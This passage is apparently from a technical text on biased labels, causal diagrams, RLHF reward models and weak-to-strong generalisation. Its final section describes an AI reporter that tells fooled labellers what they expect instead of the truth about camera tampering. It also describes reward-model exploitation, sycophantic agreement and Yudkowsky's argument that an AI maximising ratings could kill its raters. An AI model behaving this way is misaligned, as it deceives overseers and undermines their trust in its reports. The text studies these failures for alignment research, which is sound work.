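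The difference in leniency must also be unrelated to hidden risk. This condition would hold if the lenient judge were 30 percentage points more likely to release any defendant, whatever the hidden facts. It would fail if both judges jailed the 20 most worrying defendants and disagreed only about the next 30. If half of those 20 would have failed to appear, the true risk would be 26%. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for many settings and also derive bounds that do not need it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, applied a related correction to New York bail cases and found that it made predictions more accurate.

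#### Learning from experts' agreement

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when no variables are hidden. One reason is that experts may decide some cases the same way every time. If hotline staff never investigate a certain kind of call, weighting cannot recover the missing outcomes, because there are no labelled calls of that kind to weight.

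De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use the experts' decision as the label for cases where they estimate that experts would agree, and the recorded outcome for the others. Usually only one expert has seen each case, so they estimate agreement by training a model to predict the decisions and checking whether each confident prediction draws on the past decisions of many experts or only a few. On child welfare calls, the method was better at identifying high-risk cases that the usual label, removal from home, did not capture.

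The method assumes that when experts agree, they are likely to be correct, which the recorded data cannot confirm. Experts may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, just as annotators can share an error. If every doctor wrongly dismissed the same symptom, the method would turn their mistake into a training label.

#### Bounds

Developers unwilling to make these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest disease risks that fit the data. Among patients with x = 0 in the ECG example, 8.8% are tested and have the disease, and 79.7% are not tested. The overall risk would be 8.8% if none of the untested patients had the disease and 88.5% if all of them did. At x = 1, where doctors test 90% of patients, the bounds are 37.4% and 47.4%. The true risks, 14.5% and 41.5%, lie inside the bounds, but only the second range is narrow enough to be much use.

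Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply this reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Even without knowing why labels are missing, they can sometimes prove that another algorithm would be more accurate for each of two groups without being less fair.

Comparing two ways of deciding can require less information than estimating risk. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about randomised trials in which people decide some cases with a model's help and others without it. Such a trial identifies the exact difference in how well the two ways of deciding classify cases, even though some outcomes remain unknown under both. The result relies on the assumption that an outcome depends on the decision and not on how someone reached it.

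Comparing people with a model acting alone gives only bounds on the difference in their error rates, because the outcomes are uncertain for cases that the people rejected and the model would accept. If these cases are 9% of loan applications and both kinds of error matter equally, they could make the model's error rate anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 9 points higher than the people's. The trial can narrow this range by combining outcomes from both arms.

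### Decisions that change the outcome

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method, which produced readable rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent patients with asthma home would have endangered them.

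The researchers' neural networks were more accurate than simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use them. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see, such as a lower risk for pregnant women, who may also have received especially intensive treatment. Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspect the same cause.

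The diagram has two paths from asthma to death. The direct arrow, asthma → death, represents the added danger of the disease, and the path asthma → intensive care → death represents the protection from treatment. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* mentions a possible third path, in which people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a hospital earlier. The data combine the effects of all the paths. In Guerdan and colleagues' framework, death here is a decision-dependent outcome.

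Treatment can also hide a risk factor. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an example from criminology in which judges send young offenders to a programme that greatly reduces their risk. The records may then show little relation between age and reoffending, although young offenders would be more likely to reoffend than older ones without the programme.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer needs to predict deaths under current care, which is P(Y | X), while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care.

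Caruana and colleagues suggest repairs such as deleting the asthma term from the model or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term removes the apparent benefit of asthma, but other inputs, such as wheezing, may still indicate that a patient has it. Redrawing the term requires knowing how dangerous asthma would be without intensive care. The back-door adjustment can estimate this from the records if they contain enough information.

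### Predicting the outcome under a fixed decision

Let D be 1 if a patient goes to intensive care and 0 if the patient goes to an ordinary ward. Let Y(0) be 1 if the patient would die on the ordinary ward and 0 otherwise, regardless of where the patient actually went. The quantity to predict is P(Y(0) = 1 | x), which equals P(Y = 1 | x, do(D = 0)).

Selective labels fit the same notation. A lender needs to predict whether an applicant would default if it approved the loan. Similarly, Chang and Wiens write a patient's risk of disease as P(Y = 1 | x, do(S = 1)), the chance of a positive record if a doctor ordered the test.

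Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. Half of each group had severe pneumonia on arrival. Doctors decided where to send patients based on asthma and severity, and both also affect the risk of death:

| Patients | Ordinary ward: deaths / patients | Intensive care: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, mild | 10 / 100 (10%) | 8 / 400 (2%) |
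| Asthma, severe | 4 / 10 (40%) | 49 / 490 (10%) |
| No asthma, mild | 20 / 400 (5%) | 1 / 100 (1%) |
| No asthma, severe | 90 / 300 (30%) | 18 / 200 (9%) |

Overall, 7.1% of patients with asthma died, compared with 12.9% of the others. A model that used asthma as its only input would predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, even though they died more often than the others whenever severity and care were equal.

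Training only on patients from the ordinary ward does not solve the problem. On that ward, 14 of 110 patients with asthma died (12.7%), compared with 110 of 700 without it (15.7%). Asthma still looks protective because doctors left almost no severely ill patients with asthma on the ward. Severity (W) affects both the decision (D) and the outcome (Y), so the path D ← W → Y remains open.

Within each asthma group, severity satisfies the back-door criterion, because it came before the decision and blocks the remaining path. The adjustment formula from the first section, applied separately to each value of the input, is

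P(y | x, do(D = 0)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, D = 0) P(w | x)

The death rates on the ordinary ward come from the table, and the weights are the shares of mild and severe cases in the whole group:

- with asthma: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%
- without asthma: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

Asthma therefore raises the risk of death under ordinary care. The same calculation for intensive care gives 6% and 5%. Moving patients from the ordinary ward to intensive care would prevent 19 deaths per 100 patients with asthma and 12.5 per 100 without it. If beds are scarce, these differences may be a better guide to allocating them than either risk alone.

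If severity were one of the model's inputs, developers could train on ordinary-ward patients and estimate P(y | x, w, D = 0) directly, without averaging. The formula is useful when the training records contain severity but it will not be available when the model is used.

The 25% estimate depends heavily on the ten severe asthma patients who went to the ordinary ward. One more death among them would raise it to 30%, and if doctors had sent all severe asthma patients to intensive care, it would be impossible to estimate the risk from the records. The estimate also assumes that doctors used no unrecorded information when deciding where to send patients. If they kept those ten on the ward because they looked stronger than the others, even 25% would be too low. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to obtain better data would usually be unethical.

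### Feedback loops

Once a hospital uses a model, its predictions affect decisions, and those decisions affect the labels that will train the next model. To keep the diagram acyclic, each year needs its own nodes:

S₁ → Y₁ → M₂ → S₂ → Y₂ → M₃

Here S₁ is testing in the first year, Y₁ is the labels from that year, and M₂ is the model trained on them and used in the second year. Every arrow points forward in time. Each year also has its own target, with arrows from Y*₁ to Y₁ and from Y*₂ to Y₂.

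Chang and colleagues warn that such a loop can make undertesting permanent. In each of the two groups, 20% of patients have the disease, but the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. Suppose a hospital trains a model on these labels and then tests only patients with a predicted risk of at least 15%. In the second year, it tests everyone in the first group and records the correct rate of 20%, but it tests nobody in the second group and records a rate of 0%. The next model will then predict a low risk for the second group, so the hospital will again test nobody in it and will get no new labels that could correct the error.

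In this example, leaving untested patients out of the training set would have prevented the loop. In both groups, 20% of tested patients have the disease, so the first model would have recommended testing both groups. This works because the doctors' choices about whom to test in the first year depended only on the input and the group. If the doctors had also had hidden reasons for testing, the first model could still have been wrong.

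Another way to break the loop is to give everyone some chance of receiving a label. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, study decision rules that learn in repeated rounds, using the example of a university that sees grades only for students it admits. Earlier work had shown that such rules need some randomness to find the best policy. Because the university sets each applicant's chance of admission, it knows the correct weights and does not have to guess at hidden reasons. But an applicant admitted with a probability of 2% gets a weight of 50, which can make the rule change erratically between rounds. Rateike and colleagues reduced this instability by also learning from the records of rejected applicants. Random decisions also cause harm, such as defaulted loans or unnecessary medical tests.

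When decisions change outcomes, a model retrained on those outcomes can alternate between opposite errors. Suppose the pneumonia hospital retrains its model each year on the previous year's deaths and sends a group to intensive care only if its predicted risk is above 10%. The first model predicts 7.1% for patients with asthma, so they all go to the ordinary ward, where 25% die. The next model predicts 25%, so they all go to intensive care, where 6% die. The model after that predicts 6%, so they go back to the ordinary ward. A model of the risk under ordinary care would predict 25% every year, but it has to learn this from years when some patients with asthma went to the ordinary ward.

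## Preference labels used to train language models

In preference data, the label is a person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train a language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It also pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

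### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability. If the responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability that the person chooses the first response is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the person chose the second response, which had a 27% chance under the formula, training would move the two scores closer together or reverse their order.

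The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The labels can therefore show that one response is better than another, but not whether either is good.

### The diagram of a preference

The model's input now has three parts, a prompt and two responses. The diagram needs these nodes:

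- Q: the prompt
- T₁ and T₂: the texts of the two responses
- R₁ and R₂: the hidden rewards, meaning how much the person values each response
- Y: the recorded label, 1 if the person picks the first response and 0 otherwise
- C: the person's purpose, expertise or other circumstances

The prompt affects both responses. Each reward depends on the prompt, the corresponding response and C. The two rewards and annotator noise determine the label. If users write the prompts they judge, there is also an arrow C → Q.

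Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, like a drug, and the label as its outcome. They give three conditions that together allow developers to learn from recorded choices what people would choose if shown any given texts:

1. Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that this person would make when shown these texts.
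2. No unmeasured confounding: no hidden factor affects both which texts people see and what they prefer.
3. Overlap: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

The first condition can fail if something other than the texts affects the choice. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing chatbots, lists response speed as one possible influence.

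### How a user's purpose confounds the data

The second condition fails when users write their own prompts. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are doctors, and doctors write 90% of its questions about drug interactions. For one such question, 80% of doctors but 30% of other users would prefer a technical response to a plain one. Among the people who ask the question, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% prefer the technical response. If developers showed the same question and responses to users chosen at random, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% would prefer it.

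The difference comes from the back-door path Q ← C → R₁ → Y and the matching path through R₂. The 75% figure is correct for the people who usually ask this question. But it is misleading if the reward model learns that medical questions should be answered in technical language and applies this to a worried parent's question about a fever.

If developers know each user's profession, they can estimate preferences separately for doctors and non-doctors. This requires overlap within each group, so the data must include some doctors judging everyday questions and some non-doctors judging medical ones.

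Assigning prompts at random removes the arrow C → Q but not the arrows from C to the rewards. The 40% would then be an accurate average of two groups that disagree, and a language model trained on it would serve the doctors badly.

### Overlap between features

Full overlap is impossible for text, because almost every possible prompt and response is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and tone, determines the rewards. A reward model can then judge new texts as long as their combination of features has appeared before. Some combinations are rare, such as responses that are both complete and very short. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* similarly notes that people cannot choose a viewpoint that none of the responses express.

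Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when two features usually occur together. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, and generated the labels from it. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the labels. Each training set had 15,000 pairs of responses, with a different correlation between the gap in truthfulness within a pair and the gap in instruction-following. In the shifted test pairs, the more truthful response was worse at following instructions.

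| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy on shifted pairs | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Share of training pairs in which the two qualities conflict | 50% | 40% | 30% | 14% |

The last row comes from their formula for normally distributed scores, 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. Only the conflicting pairs show which quality matters more, because when one response is better on both qualities, any positive weights predict the right label.

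Correlation explains only part of the gap between the two accuracy rows. The gap is 4.8 points even with no correlation, probably because conflicting qualities partly cancel and leave the two rewards closer together. It grows to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the problem also occurs outside artificial datasets. More data would help, since some conflicting pairs remain at any correlation below 1.

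#### When purpose and prompt type coincide

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset with two parts. In one, people asked for assistance and judged which response was more helpful. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and judged which was less harmful. Other researchers had added artificial labels to each part, based on the other part's standard. With both sets of labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the standard matched the type of prompt, from 50%, equivalent to random assignment, to 100%, as in the original data.

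Researchers compared three reward models. The base model received the purpose as an extra input. The second computed one shared summary of the text and passed it to a separate output for each purpose. The third, the adversarial model, added a network that predicted the purpose from the summary, and training changed the summary to make that prediction harder. This was meant to stop the model from scoring a response higher because of the type of prompt.

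| Purpose matches prompt type | Base | Separate outputs | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

These are accuracies on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of responses to a prompt meant to provoke harm. The causally designed models did better as long as the training data contained some mismatched cases. When it contained none, all three models scored just below 55%, and the adversarial model did worst. On matched cases, the adversarial model scored 68.4% and the base model 64.1%, so a developer who tested only on matched cases would have chosen the model that generalised worst.

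All three models had access to the user's purpose, so the failure at 100% comes from a lack of overlap rather than an unmeasured confounder. Real systems rarely have this information, which makes the problem harder.

### How length, format and agreement come to predict preference

A feature of a response can predict the label in several ways. It may affect the reward directly, as when people pick a response because it looks thorough. It may also share a cause with something people value. For example, covering every part of a question tends to make a response both more complete and longer. Agreement with the user can also predict the label because the user's opinion can affect both the prompt and which response the user likes, so responses that repeat the opinion win more often whether or not it is true.

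Response length is the best-documented case. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other measured feature, after allowing for the prompt, the language model and the response's position. Its overall role was still modest. The language model and position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all the measured features, including length, raised this only to 25.6%.

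*Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that use of bold and italic text was a relevant difference between responses in 60% of comparisons from general chatbot arenas, but in only 2% of those from PRISM, a dataset about contested values. Training on PRISM would therefore give a reward model little evidence about how bold text affects preferences.

Spurious features in a reward model become more harmful when another system optimises the model's score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots, one of which had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Almost all the training movements approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour moving the spoon further in that direction rather than closer to the mouth. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly,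 but a robot trained on its scores moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. That robot succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

Whether response length is a spurious feature depends on what the labels are meant to measure. A preference for long responses is part of the target if the labels are meant to capture what people would choose, but it is label bias if they are meant to capture accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias well, and cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far.

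### Correcting the data

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) draw a diagram in which the label can be affected by a contextual signal, meaning how well each response answers the prompt, and by an artefact, which depends only on the responses, such as their length or formatting. They prove that one cannot always tell from ordinary preference data whether the diagram needs an arrow from the artefact to the label. For example, if quality and length always rose by the same amount, a score of twice the quality would fit the labels as well as quality plus length.

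The RRM method adds training pairs that contain responses borrowed from other prompts. A response written for the prompt always wins against a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses tie. Because every response can appear as a winner under its own prompt and as a loser under another, long or heavily formatted responses no longer win much more often than others. In the original 700,000 pairs, the chosen response was the longer one about 60% of the time.

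On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its choices fell from 2,992 to 1,770 characters.

These results do not rule out an effect of length on the people who made the original choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that RRM's assumptions are built in, so its guarantee depends on the assumed diagram and on the rule that borrowed responses lose. The diagram also leaves out agreement with the user. Because agreement depends on the prompt, it counts as part of the contextual signal, not as an artefact.

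*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the features that should matter. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list qualities such as factual accuracy and to rewrite a response so that one of them is better or worse. Crome always labels the better version as preferred. It also places pairs of responses under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties, much as RRM does. Developers do not have to name the spurious features, but they must trust the language model to identify the right qualities and change only one at a time.

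Crome's theoretical guarantee also assumes that changing a quality does not change any spurious feature. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since making a response clearer may also change its length. They use the ties partly to compensate for this.

### Separating features inside the model

Other methods try to separate the two kinds of feature within the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which divides the model's internal representation of a text into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the score, and a penalty limits how much information it holds. An adversarial network tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and training removes from that part the information that makes this possible.

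In a test of CausalRM, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. A standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

It isn't clear from the diagram why this worked. The phrase predicted the label in training, so the objective should move it from the non-causal part to the causal part. The limit on information may have kept it out of the causal part, but nothing in the training data marked the phrase as spurious. The test also provides little evidence about agreement with a user's opinions, although the paper describes it as a test of sycophancy.

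*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if developers can measure a spurious feature, such as length, and that feature varies enough, they can recover the features that are independent of it. But a response's completeness is not independent of its length, so the method would discard some or all of the information about completeness.

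If developers cannot measure the spurious feature, they need several annotators. Every annotator must care about all the genuine features, and no spurious feature may influence every annotator. The proof also assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features. If every annotator likes long responses, developers cannot distinguish length from a genuine feature.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that changes an existing reward model without retraining it. CIRM finds the internal units whose activity correlates most with five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. It then fixes these units at their median values whenever the model scores a response. In causal terms, it holds a mediator fixed to estimate the response's direct effect on the score. This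 assumes that the units carry little other useful information.

| Method | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | RewardBench | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| Crome | RewardBench | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| CausalRM | Conversations from four other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| CIRM, smaller model | RM-Bench | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| CIRM, larger model | RM-Bench | 71.3% | 71.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and training data differ. RRM reached only 82.5% when Srivastava and colleagues trained it on the same data as Crome. CIRM's gains on this kind of test are small and mixed, but language models trained on its preferences usually scored better than those trained on preferences from the uncorrected model.

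### Why a corrected reward model can still fail

Removing one spurious feature can make another more important. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a reward that penalised length. As the penalty rose, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked.

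A penalty on length could similarly favour responses that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. In their training experiment, however, agreement did not change significantly.

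They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response is known. Whether a correction succeeds depends on the responses the language model produces after training, which a fixed set may not contain. Developers have to use the corrected reward model to train a language model or select its responses, then measure the quality of those responses along with other features such as confidence and agreement. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded.

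### What randomised prompts and edited responses would add

Assigning prompts to people at random would remove confounding by the user's purpose and improve overlap. In the HH-RLHF experiment, moving from complete matching to random assignment raised the base model's accuracy on mismatched cases from 54.9% to 60.0%, but lowered it on matched cases from 64.1% to 60.9%. Random assignment would also require people to judge responses to questions they would never ask, and some would lack the knowledge to do it well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest also asking people to explain their choices, which could reveal purposes that the label does not record.

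Randomising prompts does not separate length from completeness, because the two still occur together in responses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a rating depends on the responses shown as well as the question. Developers can vary those responses by editing one feature at a time. Suppose 1,000 people each compare a correct answer with a wordier version of it, in random order, and 600 choose the wordier one. If the edit changed nothing else, length itself affected the choice. Ordinary data in which 60% of chosen responses are longer cannot establish this.

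Crome labels edited pairs by rule, which teaches the reward model what its developers consider better but provides no new evidence about what people prefer. *One Bias After Another* makes correct answers to mathematics questions more verbose to test whether length alone leads a reward model to prefer a wrong answer. Mathematics suits this test because an answer can become much longer and remain correct. In open conversation, a longer rewrite often also adds information or changes the tone, so people may be responding to more than length.

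## Whether a model learns the target or the labelling process

Reward models can learn that people prefer long responses as well as good ones. A more general argument predicts that any sufficiently capable model will learn its labellers' systematic errors:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting the recorded label, Y.
2. If Y differs from the target, Y*, in ways that the input reveals, the best predictor of Y repeats those differences.
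3. More capable models come closer to the best predictor of Y.
4. More capable models therefore learn the labellers' errors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" and concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. That conclusion also assumes that the AI pursues high ratings without restraint and that the ratings are badly wrong in some situation the AI could bring about. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant asks why a slightly inaccurate reward model would be catastrophic. The other replies that small errors would be tolerable, but that in some situations human ratings are very far from what people want.

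The first step of the argument is true of ordinary supervised training, because the training file contains Y and not Y*. As in the Oracle Test, a model that predicted Y perfectly would still be wrong wherever Y differs from Y*. It is less clear which errors in Y the best predictor repeats and how close real models come to that predictor.

### Two predictors on one diagram

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same problem in models that answer questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a planned series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Latent knowledge is what the predictor has worked out but the video does not show, for example that a thief will tamper with the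 camera. The reporter learns from answers that people give after watching videos.

A simplified diagram of one training label has five nodes:

- X: the input, meaning the situation at the start and the planned actions
- Y*: whether the diamond is still in the vault afterwards
- T: whether anyone has tampered with the camera
- V: what the camera shows afterwards
- Y: the labeller's answer

The arrows are X → Y*, X → T, Y* → V, T → V, V → Y and X → Y. There is no arrow from Y* to Y, because the labeller learns about the diamond only from the video and the plan.

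Two reporters could fit this diagram. The direct translator gives the AI's own estimate of Y*. The human simulator works out V and then predicts Y, the answer a person would give after seeing that video. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* defines an idealised version of this answer, in which the person uses Bayes' rule to infer what probably happened from what they observed and answers accordingly.

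Suppose a training set has 10,000 videos, and that labellers make no mistakes except when tampering fools them:

| Training set | Labels the direct translator matches | Labels the human simulator matches |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tampering fools the labellers in 100 videos | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| The same 100 videos, labelled by someone who knows the truth | 10,000 | 9,900 |

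If the labels are always right because nothing fools the labellers, both reporters match every training label and would differ only later, when the AI meets or plans tampering that people can't detect. If the labellers are sometimes fooled, the human simulator fits the labels better. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano argues that if developers keep adding labels with uncorrected mistakes, training will eventually converge on predicting the labellers' answers, even if it favoured honest answers at first.

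### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Image classifiers can be accurate even when most of their training labels are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added randomly labelled examples to standard datasets and tested the trained models on correct labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

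This works because a classifier can learn the right answer as long as it is the most common label. In the MNIST experiment, a tenth of the random labels were right by chance, so each digit had its correct label 10.9% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels 9.9% of the time. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels' effects on training roughly cancel out, while the correct labels' effects add up. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with K classes, evenly spread errors and unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten classes the limit is 90%, slightly above the 89.1% of labels that were wrong in the MNIST experiment.

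To tolerate more random labels, the network needs more correct ones. With ten random labels per correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. With 50, it needed about 10,000 correct labels, which brings the total to about 510,000.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy barely changed until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. If the two are equally common, even a perfect predictor of the labels can only guess between them. All these experiments used random or class-dependent noise, so they did not test errors that the input helps to predict.

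Suppose a dataset has 10,000 handwritten sevens, of which 1,000 have a bar through the stem, and annotators label 1,000 of the sevens "1". If they choose the 1,000 at random, about 90% of barred sevens and 90% of plain ones still have the right label. A classifier that predicts the most common label for each kind will output "7" for both and always be right. If the annotators instead mislabel every barred seven, the same method will output "1" for barred sevens and "7" for plain ones, which matches every label but is wrong for 10% of the sevens. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

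Errors in fewer than half of the labels can leave a classifier's choice between two answers unchanged but still distort how it ranks examples. This problem affects reward models more, because their scores are used to train other models.

### Whether the truth is easier to learn

The best predictor of the labels may be hard to find. A model trained on a large amount of text or images may already represent sevens or truthful answers well, and may need only a few labels to identify the concept the developers mean. Learning exactly where the labellers go wrong could take longer.

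Christiano gives a reason to doubt this. A capable model of the world already includes people, so predicting their answers may require little more than finding the labelling process within it. Answering honestly requires rules for translating the model's own concepts into human language. Christiano illustrates the difference with invented numbers, assuming that predicting the labellers takes 1,000 bits of information on top of the world model and translating takes 10,000.

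Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much of a weak supervisor's error a stronger model copies. They trained a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels was recovered. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a stronger image model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 42%.

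The main experiments used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | More than 20% with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot responses | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

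Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, so they did not copy every error. But they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment required correct labels.

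Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, contrary to the argument's third step. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two small models tend to make similar mistakes even when both learn from correct labels. Some of the decline in repeated errors would therefore have happened without any resistance to wrong labels.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This reward helps only if the student's predictions are better than the labels.

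Other tests kept the number of errors the same but changed how easily the student could predict them. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could imitate it almost perfectly and improved little on it. In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added to every question a sentence stating the supervisor's answer. The share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence reward.

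These results support the argument when errors are easy to predict, but they also show that greater capability alone does not always lead a model to copy errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at predicting people, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors. Their language models had also learned from text in which people performed the tasks well, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. The AlexNet test avoided the second problem because its student model had not previously been trained on labels for the task.

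### What a student inherits from its supervisor

Later theory makes this dependence more exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that combine a fixed set of features, with unlimited examples from the supervisor. They divide the supervisor's error into a part the student's features can represent, e∥, and a part they cannot, e⊥. If A is the student's mean squared error after training on correct labels, then

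supervisor's mean squared error = ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

student's mean squared error = A + ‖e∥‖²

The student inherits e∥ in full and filters out e⊥, so it beats its supervisor only if ‖e⊥‖² is larger than A. Giving the student more features reduces A but also makes it inherit more of the supervisor's error, and a student that could represent every function would copy its supervisor exactly.

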